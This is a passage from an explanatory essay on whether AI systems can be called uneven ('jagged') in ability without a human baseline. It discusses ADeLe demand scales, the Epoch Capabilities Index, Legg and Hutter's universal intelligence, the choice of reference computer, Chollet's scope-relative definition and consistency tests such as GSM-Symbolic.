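Someone also has to decide what counts as one task. For a single pair of panels, the whole solution is "left" or "right", which takes one bit, and a program could just store it. Hernández-Orallo argues that a single problem has a difficulty only as part of a larger set, as 30 + 0 is an easy case of addition. Learning to add and adding two particular numbers are also different tasks with different difficulties. The length of a program also depends on the computer it is written for, and this matters more when the aim is to cover all possible tasks.

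A difficulty scale based on resources needn't match what people find difficult. Recognizing a cat, which people find effortless, might require a much longer program than multiplying large numbers. On such a scale, some of the failures that make AI systems look jagged could count as failures at hard tasks.

It is unclear how to test this on cases like a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. For the proof, the resources needed give at least a rough upper limit on difficulty. A short program could try every possible text until a proof checker accepted one. If the shortest proof is *n* bits long, this could take about 2*ⁿ* attempts, so the difficulty of finding it is at most a little more than *n*. Freelance projects have no such checker, so calculating the resources needed would have to start with a human judgment of what counts as success.

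## What makes strength in one ability comparable with strength in another?

Even with a perfect scale of difficulty for mathematics and another for planning, we couldn't tell which of the two an AI system does better without a rule for matching levels on one scale with levels on the other. The decathlon's scoring table is such a rule. An athlete who clears 2 meters in the high jump and 7 meters in the long jump gets just over 800 points for each, so the two jumps count as about equally good. But people chose that table, and under a different one the same athlete could count as a better high jumper than long jumper.

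To compare strength in two abilities, we need a common unit that matches levels of one with levels of the other. Without one, it has no definite meaning to say that a system is "better at mathematics than at planning" or that its abilities differ greatly in level. Percentages of correct answers don't provide a common unit, because they depend on how hard the questions are. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of reasoning and below 15% on a more demanding one.

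Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always stands for the same difference in temperature. Getting 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test instead of 4, for example, doesn't make someone 50% better at mathematics. This makes scores hard to compare even within a single ability. A common unit for two abilities would have to match the size of the steps on their scales as well as the starting points.

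Researchers could base a common unit on how rare an ability is among people, how a system compares with other AI systems, or the resources needed to reach a given level.

### Rarity among people

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; later version in *Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed 18 scales for rating what a task demands. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modeling other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. They call the resulting collection of rated questions ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

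Each scale runs from 0, for a task that doesn't need the ability at all, to 5, for a very high demand. Its written guide describes every level and gives three examples. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, used these guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of 900, and GPT-4o's ratings were close to their consensus.

To profile an AI model, the researchers run it on all the questions, then examine one ability at a time. At each level of that ability, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, so that a failure is more likely to reflect weakness in that ability. They then fit a curve to its success rate across levels, and the model's level is where it has a 50% chance of success.

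Meta's Llama-3.1-405B reached level 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. If the researchers had included the level-5 questions 500 times, its average would have dropped below 40%, but its level would still have been 4.3.

In the profiles of 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason step by step were better at logic and quantities. They were also better at modeling minds, which is more surprising, although only about 300 questions tested that ability. These findings compare different models on the same scale, so they don't need a common unit across abilities. A common unit is needed only to say that a given model is better at logic than at modeling minds.

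### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues also trained a separate predictor for each model. It estimates the model's chance of answering a question correctly, using only the question's 18 ratings and a number for how hard the answer is to guess. The researchers judged each predictor by how often it gave a higher chance to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would do this half the time.

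In a 2026 post, the ADeLe Team summarizes the results of the *Nature* version. For GPT-4o, the predictor's score was 0.88 on new questions from tasks it had seen and 0.85 on questions from tasks it had not seen. Across the 15 models, its scores on unseen tasks ranged from 0.73 to 0.85.

Microsoft describes the method as about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure appears to be the 0.88 score for familiar tasks, which isn't a percentage of correct predictions. The preprint also ran a harder test, on whole benchmarks left out of the predictors' training data. The predictors averaged 0.75 there, compared with 0.69 for a language model trained to predict success from the text of the question. The models in these tests are now old, but the advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks is good evidence that the ratings measure real properties of the questions.

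### Why a 4 is supposed to equal a 4

A model's profile in ADeLe depends on its own answers and the ratings, so testing more AI systems would not change it. But a 4 in logic is equal to a 4 in modeling minds only by reference to people.

Zhou and colleagues started with knowledge, treating levels 1 to 5 as roughly elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. They used education statistics to estimate that about one person in 10^(*l*−1) would answer a question at level *l* correctly. They then applied this as a rule of thumb to all the other scales.

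| Level | People who can solve such a task |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly everyone |
| 2 | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 |

They also give a more exact version, in which a random group of 10*ˡ* people should have at least a 95% chance of including someone who can solve a level-*l* task. By that standard, at least 3 people in 10,000 can solve a level-4 task.

The rule is based on education statistics rather than on people's answers to the rated questions, and it can differ from the written guides. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest this might be a level-4 demand on modeling minds. Under the rule, only one person in 1,000 should then pass, but most five-year-olds do. They mention the test only as an illustration,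 but if the guides are this far from the rule on one scale and close to it on another, abilities rated at the same level on the two scales aren't equally rare.

Measuring ability by how few people have it also builds human strengths into the unit. The rule puts anything that nearly everyone can do, such as recognizing a face, at level 1, so a machine that struggles with it will seem to have a deep weakness. The human-based jaggedness index has the same feature for the same reason.

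### Changing the rule

Another rule could change which of a system's abilities looks weakest. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of success at each task in this invented table. The last column uses a different rule, in which each level doubles the time a skilled person needs, starting from one minute.

| Ability | People who can do the task | Level by rarity | Time a skilled person needs | Level by time |
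|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 16 minutes | 4 |
| Planning | 1 in 100 | 3 | 256 minutes | 8 |
| Negotiation | 1 in 10 | 2 | 64 minutes | 6 |

Mathematics is the system's greatest strength if we compare abilities by how few people can do a task, but its greatest weakness if we compare them by how long a task takes. Yet the two rules give many of the same predictions. If, within each ability, the tasks that fewer people can do also take longer, a planning task that one person in 10 can do will take less than 256 minutes. It is then below the system's limit under both rules, so both predict that the system will probably succeed.

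ADeLe makes its predictions with random forests, which combine many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3. If the researchers renumbered the levels of logical reasoning as 0, 1, 5, 6, 20 and 50, the trees would use different cutoffs but make practically the same predictions. ADeLe's good predictions are therefore evidence that the levels within each ability are in a sensible order, but they can't show that a 4 means the same thing in two abilities.

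The common unit affects the profiles themselves as well as how we read them. The researchers decide which questions count toward an ability by comparing that ability's level with the levels of all the others. Raising every rating for logic by one would change which questions they keep, so it might also change a model's level in geography or planning.

### A profile without a fixed zero

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, from August 2026, adopts ADeLe's method of rating questions and profiles six AI systems from Google and OpenAI on eight broad abilities, using 19,535 questions. It makes weaker claims about the levels than ADeLe does. The researchers had a rough share of the population in mind when they wrote their guides, but they don't claim that a level corresponds to any fixed share. They also don't assume that a level-4 demand on working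 memory equals a level-4 demand on understanding other minds.

For each ability that a question needs, their statistical model calculates a margin:

*m* = *c* − *d*

The system's level in the ability is *c*, and the question's demand is *d*. The model combines the margins into a single number *M*, in which the smallest margins count most, and the chance of success is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*α* + *M*))

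If we raise all of a system's levels by 2 and lower the constant *α* by 2, every prediction stays the same. We can therefore tell from the system's answers which abilities are higher than others on these scales, but not how high any of them is.

The researchers dealt with this by assuming that all six systems have the same *α* and estimating it from their combined answers. They tested this on 20 simulated systems whose true overall levels they knew. The estimated levels had a correlation of 0.98 with the true ones when the systems shared an *α*, compared with 0.12 when each had its own. But sharing *α* makes the zero point depend on which systems are analysed together, so the researchers warn against comparing levels from separate analyses.

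Shifting this zero moves all of a system's abilities up or down together, so it can't make the system more or less uneven. Unevenness depends instead on how each scale numbers its levels. On average, the six systems reached 5.59 in semantic memory (memory for facts) and 0.29 in object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight). If the researchers had numbered each demand for object permanence one level higher, that average would have risen to about 1.29, but the predictions would have been practically the same.

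Closing the gap would take more than five such steps on a scale that only goes up to 5, so different numbering is unlikely to explain all of it. But the estimate for object permanence is also the hardest to separate from the others. Different numbering could easily explain smaller gaps, such as the one between language (4.02) and the ability to combine and control information (3.70).

All six systems had similarly shaped profiles. AI systems may share these strengths and weaknesses, but some scales may also be stricter than others, which would lower every system's scores for the same abilities. The systems' answers fit either explanation. The researchers hope to profile people with the same questions. That would show which scales are strict for people, but adjusting the scales accordingly would make people the baseline again.

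This problem affects the study's practical conclusions less. To judge how well a system suits a workplace activity, the researchers average its levels, giving more weight to the abilities that employees consider important. Renumbering one scale adds the same amount to every system's score for an activity, so the order of the systems doesn't change. Gemini 3.1 Pro would still come first for all 18 activities, but the activities it suits best could change.

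### Other AI systems as the unit

We could also match levels of different abilities using AI systems as the standard instead of people. A result in mathematics would then be equal to a result in planning if both were equally impressive for an AI system.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for tests of people, is one way to do this. It starts from a record of who answered which question correctly and estimates everyone's ability and every question's difficulty at the same time. A common version is

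*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−*a*(*θ* − *b*))

The test taker's ability is *θ*, the question's difficulty is *b*, and *a* sets how sharply the question separates strong test takers from weak ones. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues note that all these numbers may change if a very different group takes the test. They add that some researchers say the ability scale could be stretched or squeezed in any way that preserves the order, and the model would be equally valid.

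Factor analysis uses the correlations between tests to look for a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that explain most of the differences between test takers. For example, if systems that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in coding, a single factor may account for both.

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts AI models on a single scale. Epoch AI, the research group that produces it, says the index combines 41 benchmarks and estimates the difficulty of each from models that have taken several of them. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model's score can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds new models, even if the model's own results stay the same. When the index came out, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, but this relationship may not last. Lewis compares the index to IQ,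 where the size of each step also depends on the assumptions of the statistical model.

Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as we would expect from a model with an overall score of 160. This gives "better at mathematics than in general" a precise meaning, defined by comparison with other language models.

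By this measure, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's models tend to show the pattern in its title. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since it was no more than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. But the scores can't show whether AI models as a group are better at software engineering than at mathematics, because Epoch AI adjusts both scales to match the general one.

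### One large dimension and a small one

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) examined how benchmark scores vary together, using principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The largest component accounted for about half of the variation. The benchmarks with the most weight in this component all had positive weights of similar size, so a model that scores high on it does well across the benchmarks.

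A second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were relatively good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Claude, which explains the title. The remaining components looked like noise.

Other results from Epoch AI also suggest that models mostly differ in how good they are overall. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, which means that two typical benchmarks rank roughly three out of four pairs of models in the same order. Even for benchmarks from different categories, the median was 0.68. Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises some of these correlations. Among models released in the same month, differences in their relative strengths might matter more.

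Models' abilities may be uneven even if a single component explains all the differences between them. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on reading, and 30%, 40% and 50% on counting line crossings. The gaps between the models are the same on both tasks, so one component explains them, and no model looks uneven next to the others. But people who find both tasks easy would call all three jagged, because all three are weak at counting line crossings.

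The ADeLe Team considers it inconsistent to believe both that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that they are jagged. The example shows that both can be true. Factor analysis describes how models differ from one another, whereas most claims about jaggedness compare models with people. The team notes that if nearly all models of a generation have a capability, or nearly all lack it, factor analysis won't find it. That is a good reason not to treat the number of factors as the number of abilities, and without that assumption, the two beliefs are consistent.

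### Adding copies of an odd system

Copies of a program can distort a unit based on AI systems, just as they can distort a population-based scale of difficulty. Suppose nine models score 10, 20, and so on up to 90 in coding, and each scores the same in mathematics as in coding. A developer then releases a tenth model, which scores 90 in coding and 10 in mathematics, under several names.

| Odd models in the population | Correlation between coding and mathematics | Variation explained by the largest component | What the component measures |
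|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | Being good at both |
| 1 | 0.61 | 81% | Being good at both |
| 5 | 0.08 | 54% | Being good at both |
| 10 | −0.12 | 56% | Being better at coding than at mathematics |

With ten copies, the main difference between models changes from how good they are to which subject they are relatively better at, even though the original nine are all unchanged.

Researchers can remove exact copies, and Epoch AI merges results for the same model at different reasoning settings. But companies release many similar versions of their models, and researchers still have to decide whether two successive versions of Claude count as one system or two. The ADeLe Team gives an example of unstable results. One 2023 study found three factors in language models, another found one, and Epoch AI found two components. The team attributes the differences to changes in the population of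 AI systems and to benchmark sets that were too small and not varied enough. The different statistical methods may also have contributed.

### Cost as the unit

Money, time and computation are measured in the same units whether they are used for mathematics or for planning. We could therefore call levels of two different abilities equal if they take equal resources to reach.

This unit has some advantages. It has a natural zero, and Zhou and colleagues start their own scales at zero partly because it is possible to use no computation at all. It also works for tasks that only one AI system can do, since that system's success still takes a certain amount of computation. And if planning turned out to need far more computation than mathematics, a system that was weak at planning by human standards might not be weak when measured in computation.

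If we compare abilities by how much they cost to train, the result depends on technology. Suppose it takes $40 million of training to reach a system's level in mathematics and $10 million to reach its level in planning. By this measure, the system is stronger in mathematics. If someone then invents a training method that cuts the cost for mathematics to $5 million, the same system becomes stronger in planning, although none of its answers have changed. We could avoid this by using the lowest possible cost instead of the lowest known one, as Levin's Kt does for the resources needed to find a solution, but nobody knows the lowest possible cost of becoming good at planning.

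It may be impossible to say what a single ability costs to train, because training often improves several at once. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so anything that improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and models improve broadly only because customers want them to.

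In the contingent world, each ability has its own training cost. In the deep world, the same training produces both mathematics and planning, so any division of its cost between them is arbitrary, like dividing the cost of feeding a sheep between wool and meat. Epoch AI sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. The truth could easily be a mixture, with separate costs for some abilities and only shared costs for others.

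Which ability ranks higher can also depend on the resource we measure. Planning an event may involve days of waiting for replies but very little computation, while a long proof may take a huge amount of computation in a single afternoon. An AI system that can do both has reached a higher level in planning if we count time, and in mathematics if we count computation. Time also depends on who or what does the task. ADeLe's scale for task length uses the time a competent person needs, which makes people the baseline again, while a machine's time depends on the chips it runs on.

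## Can breadth be defined over all possible tasks?

A common unit would let us compare levels in mathematics and planning, but someone would still have to choose which abilities to measure. The most ambitious way to drop the human baseline is to count every possible task. A system would then be broad if it succeeded at a large share of those tasks, whether or not people can do them or care about them.

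Averaging over tasks requires a task distribution, which gives each task a weight. Equal weights make all learners equally broad, even though they seem like the neutral choice.

### When every task counts equally

Suppose a rule labels each of three objects 0 or 1. A learner sees the first two labels and has to predict the third. The eight possible rules, from 000 to 111, are equally likely. If the learner sees 1 and 1, only 110 and 111 remain, so any prediction is right under one rule and wrong under the other. The same is true for every other pair of labels. A learner that repeats the last label it saw is right under four of the eight rules, and so is one that always predicts the opposite.

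This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a simple general version. If there are *k* possible labels and all rules are equally likely, every learning method gets an average of (*k* − 1)/*k* of the unseen cases wrong, whatever examples it was trained on, because those examples carry no information about the other cases. On this assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

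A person, a language model and a tossed coin would therefore be equally broad. Their profiles don't separate them much either. Any learner that doesn't rely on chance is right under four rules and wrong under the other four. The coin has a 50% chance of being right under every rule, so it has the smoothest profile.

The theorem covers only tasks that require a system to go beyond its examples. Adding up a restaurant bill doesn't require this, because the bill contains everything needed for the answer. But handling new cases is a large part of what people mean by breadth.

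Weighting all the rules equally is an odd choice because almost all of them, like almost all the functions in LeCun's count, have no pattern. The average therefore mostly measures success at predicting noise. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), the theorem's practical relevance depends on which problems the real world contains and how well a learner's assumptions fit them.

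Other weights can break the tie. Suppose 000 and 111 each have a probability of 30%, and the other six rules share the remaining 40% equally. The learner that repeats the last label is right 73% of the time, and the one that predicts the opposite is right 27% of the time. If 001 and 110 are the two rules with 30% each instead, the results swap. Unequal weights don't always break the tie, though. If 110 and 111 have 30% each, both learners are right 50% of the time.

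### Giving simple tasks more weight

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed weights that favor simple tasks. They start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar when it is right. Always guessing one head is best if the coins are fair, but a good agent would change its guess if they turned out to be biased.

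They define the universal intelligence of an agent *π* as

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *μ* is an environment, and Σ sums over every environment that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so one environment with a 10-bit description counts as much as 1,024 environments with 20-bit descriptions.

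Equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests rely on it too. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. Since the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply. Lattimore and Hutter proved that a learner can beat chance under weights of this kind, though they call their result extremely weak.

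By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A simple program that remembers which actions have led to reward would score higher. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialized for processing information from the senses.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the definition non-anthropocentric. No program can calculate the score exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable, but researchers still use it as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) draws on it to treat general intelligence as a continuum.

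*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simple ones more weight. The objection is fair, because the razor is advice about what to believe when several explanations fit, and it doesn't follow that success in a simple environment should count for more. Legg and Hutter want a test that rewards agents, on average, for using the razor. But if the tasks that matter most in some world are complex, the test could favor the wrong agents there.

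### A high average is not an even profile

Universal intelligence measures overall success, not how evenly an agent succeeds. Suppose there are just three environments, with weights of 50%, 25% and 25%. An agent that earns half the possible reward in each scores 0.5, and so does an agent that earns everything in the first and nothing in the others.

Measuring evenness would take a further definition, such as the weighted standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0 for the first agent and 0.5 for the second. But no agent can be perfectly even by this measure when all environments count. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that these environments include a "heaven", where every agent always gets the full reward of 1, and a "hell", where every agent always gets 0. We could divide each reward by the best one possible, but in hell that means dividing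 zero by zero. The human-based index has the same problem with tasks that neither people nor the system can do.

### The choice of computer

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A program that describes a maze, for example, is shorter in a language with a built-in command for drawing grids. To fix the language, theorists choose a reference computer, formally a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other computer.

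An invented example with two agents, X and Y, shows how the choice can reverse a ranking:

| Environment | Bits on computer 1 | Bits on computer 2 | X's reward | Y's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Card game | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Number series | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total, computer 1 | | | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Weighted total, computer 2 | | | 0.29 | 0.60 |

On computer 1, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and X is well ahead. Computer 2 swaps the weights of the maze and the number series, and Y is ahead by an even larger margin. Real descriptions would be much longer, but adding 200 bits to each would shrink all the totals by the same factor and leave the order unchanged.

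An agent that did at least as well as X and Y in all three environments would come first on both computers. With a short list of tasks, some pairs of minds can be ranked this way, whatever weights the tasks are given. Leike and Hutter prove that no pair can be when every computable environment counts. For any two agents that act differently somewhere, there is an environment that leads up to the first situation where they differ. From then on, it gives the full reward to an agent that acts as the supposedly weaker one does, and nothing to any other. The supposedly weaker agent does better there, and either agent can be given that role, so neither is at least as good as the other everywhere.

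Leike and Hutter's other results concern AIXI, a theoretical agent that has the highest possible universal intelligence for a given reference computer. They prove that:

- If one computer defines AIXI and another supplies the weights for scoring it, AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score.
- For any version of AIXI, some weights give it a score close to 0 while other agents score close to 1.
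- Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the highest possible score on some reference computer.
- If only a fixed number of steps count, some reference computer makes all agents exactly equal, as in the no-free-lunch theorem.

The proof of the second result uses an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. It gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and shares the rest among all environments as before. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. The weights are still legitimate because every environment keeps some weight.

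### Are natural computers similar enough?

Leike and Hutter call the computers in their proofs unnatural, and their results don't show that an ordinary computer would produce such absurd rankings. Legg and Hutter had conceded in 2007 that changing the computer can change agents' relative intelligence. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference computers were simple, and they reported that natural choices of computer did not much affect the order of their simple example agents.

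The usual defense is that any reference computer can run another's programs through a translator, so switching computers lengthens a description by at most the translator's fixed length. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that theorists therefore treat the choice of computer as largely insignificant and prove theorems that hold for every universal computer.

This works well for long descriptions but less well for weights, because a fixed number of bits becomes a multiplying factor. With a 100-bit translator, an environment's weight can change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Lattimore and Hutter put the constants for simple transformations at around 100 to 500 bits on a natural computer. These are upper limits, and the actual changes could be much smaller. If all descriptions grew by about the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, but the theorem doesn't guarantee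 this.

The defense is also stronger for prediction than for ranking. Leike and Hutter explain that when a system predicts a computable sequence, changing the reference computer adds only a limited number of errors. New data eventually correct a bad starting assumption. They can't correct a ranking of agents this way, because its weights are fixed in advance.

Requiring short translators wouldn't solve the problem. One of Leike and Hutter's rigged computers makes AIXI follow a chosen policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a set level. If that level is 0.001, the rigged computer needs at most 10 extra bits to run the original computer's programs. Translating the other way takes a description of the policy plus some overhead, and that description is very short if the policy is to do nothing. A translator's length also depends on the computer used to measure it, so someone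 would have to choose that computer first.

Attempts to find a natural computer have not settled which one to use. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined computers that randomly switch to imitating one another, with switches more likely when the translator is shorter. The long-run share of time spent on each computer could have served as a neutral weighting, but no stable distribution exists. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers only a partial answer, a condition that any suitable class of computers would have to meet. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) mentions another approach, by Sunehag and Hutter, who start from one computer and build "better" ones on which highly useful programs are short, which requires a judgment about what is useful.

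The defense probably works for comparing Deep Blue with a program that can learn a little about almost anything. It is much weaker for comparing people with AI systems, because each is better than the other at many tasks, and the ranking could depend on which of those tasks have short descriptions.

### Stating the scope instead

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, drew the opposite lesson from the no-free-lunch theorem. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that a system can learn only by making assumptions, so its intelligence is always relative to some scope of tasks. The paper introduced the colored-grid puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1.

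Chollet considers human intelligence broad but highly specialized. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a small number of points. When they have to find the longest route, they do worse than they would by simply going to the farthest remaining point each time.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a scope of tasks. Leaving out some details, each task contributes

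value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over the scope. Priors are the share of a solution that the system has from the start, and experience is the relevant new information it gets in training. Generalization difficulty is high when the simplest solution to the training cases is of little help with the test cases. The value says how much we care about the task.

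Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a value of 1 and a generalization difficulty of 0.5. Both have priors of 0.1, but one needs 0.4 units of experience and the other 0.9. The task contributes 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1 to the first system's intelligence score and 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5 to the second's, so the first counts as twice as intelligent on this task even though both are equally skilled. Dividing by priors and experience is meant to stop developers from getting a high score through unlimited training data or built-in knowledge.

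A fair comparison between AI and people also requires that both start with similar prior knowledge. Chollet therefore wants test designers to list the knowledge their tests assume, and bases the puzzles on four kinds that people seem to be born with: objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. The puzzles use no words or learned symbols such as arrows. Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter's attempt to avoid a human standard and writes that an "anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary".

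That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. It shows that we need a scope, but we could state one for ravens or for software that manages power grids. Chollet argues, more practically, that human-relevant tasks are the only scope we can now meaningfully assess.

The definition also depends on the choice of reference computer, because priors, experience and generalization difficulty are all calculated from program lengths. But they are ratios of lengths rather than powers of two, so a difference of 100 bits matters little if the solution is 10,000 bits long. Because the result is an average, it can't distinguish a system that learns everything in the scope fairly well from one that learns half of it very well and the rest not at all.

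### Choosing difficulty first

A third approach keeps the wide range of tasks but changes the order of the decisions. In *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) calls Legg and Hutter's formula a "metadefinition" because a suitable reference computer can turn it into virtually any measure of performance. Another complaint is that the formula gives most of the weight to a few very simple environments, whereas a test should arguably weight hard tasks at least as heavily as easy ones.

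Hernández-Orallo proposes choosing a measure of difficulty first, then weighting each level of difficulty, and then choosing the tasks within each level. Difficulty is again based on the length of the shortest program that does a task acceptably well, but running time doesn't count. An environment that always gives the full reward ("heaven") therefore has the lowest difficulty, however complicated it is. Testers can leave it out, along with "hell", where no program does acceptably well and difficulty is infinite.

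With this measure, every level of difficulty can count equally without the total becoming infinite. An 80-bit program can't do a task of difficulty 90 acceptably, because if it did, the task's difficulty would be at most 80. Its success rate is therefore zero above 80. Program length no longer sets this limit if difficulty also includes running time, as in Levin's Kt, because a short program may solve a very hard task by running for a very long time.

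The range of levels can still change a ranking. Suppose one agent completes 90% of tasks at each level up to difficulty 10 and none beyond, while another completes 60% at each level up to difficulty 20. If all levels count equally, the first agent leads by 9 to 6 when the test stops at 10, but the second leads by 12 to 9 when it stops at 20.

Sorting tasks by difficulty also makes it possible to apply the generality measure, which shows whether an agent's successes follow the order of difficulty. But an agent can perform evenly across difficulty levels and still have uneven abilities. If it can do all the mathematics and none of the planning, its success rate at every level is 90% when 90% of the tasks are mathematics and 10% when 10% are. Hernández-Orallo suggests giving simpler tasks more weight within each level, but acknowledges that this weighting again depends on the reference computer.

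### What is left to choose

| Definition | What its user still has to choose |
|---|---|
| Equal weights for all rules | The possible cases and labels (all learners then tie) |
| Legg and Hutter | The reference computer |
| Chollet | The scope, the value of each task, the skill required and the prior knowledge allowed |
| Hernández-Orallo | What counts as acceptable, the weight of each level, the tasks within it and the reference computer |

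In practice, users often make these choices directly. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which relates intelligence to energy use, starts from Legg and Hutter's formula but replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks and a weight for each.

None of these choices has to involve people. Someone could pick a reference computer at random and use it to rank people and AI systems without any human baseline. But another random pick might reverse the ranking, and we would have no obvious reason to trust one ranking more than the other. Weights based on the tasks people need done would give us a reason, but they would also make people part of the measure again.

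## Can a system be uneven by its own standard?

One way to avoid a human baseline is to compare a system only with itself. If it solves one problem but fails a provably equivalent one, its success is evidence that it could have solved both. The same seems true if it can do every step of a task but can't combine them. This is probably the best argument that some unevenness is a property of the system itself.

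Suppose someone tells a model that it is raining, and that if it is raining, the ground is wet. The model correctly answers that the ground is wet. The person then replaces the second statement with "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining", which is logically equivalent. If the model now answers differently, it has contradicted itself, regardless of how people would do on the same questions.

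### Telling inconsistency from luck

A simple measure of inconsistency is the share of pairs of equivalent problems in which the system solves only one. If this happens in 18 out of 100 pairs, the system's score is 18%.

Luck can also produce such a score. Suppose system A has a 90% chance of success on every question, however it is worded. Out of 100 pairs, it will on average solve both versions of 81, one version of 18, and neither version of 1. System B gets the same results, but it either always solves or always fails a given question. After one run, nobody could tell them apart. In a second run, A would mostly fail different questions, while B would fail the same ones again.

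We can therefore compare how often the outcome differs between two wordings with how often it differs when we repeat the same wording.

| System | Outcomes differ between wordings | Outcomes differ when the same wording is repeated | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | 18% | 0% |
| B | 18% | 0% | 18% |

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the system's success rates on the two versions of a problem. The chance that the outcomes differ between versions is *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁). When we repeat a version, the average chance is *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂). Subtracting gives

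excess = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The excess can be computed without human scores, and its average over all pairs is zero only if the system does equally well on both versions of every problem. System A is unreliable but not sensitive to wording, while system B is sensitive to it.

### Rewording, renaming and renumbering

The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, the 2024 work by Apple researchers that included the problem about small kiwis. It also gave school word problems new names and numbers, which changed models' scores by up to 15%, according to *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026). Kutakh repeated this part of the test on 1,000 pairs of problems with a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and its accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.6%. The model solved only the original problem in 18 pairs and only the altered one in 5, so the outcomes differed in 2.3% of pairs.

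A problem with new numbers is not strictly equivalent to the original, because it has a different answer and the arithmetic may be harder. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) tests whether larger numbers could have caused the original GSM-Symbolic results.

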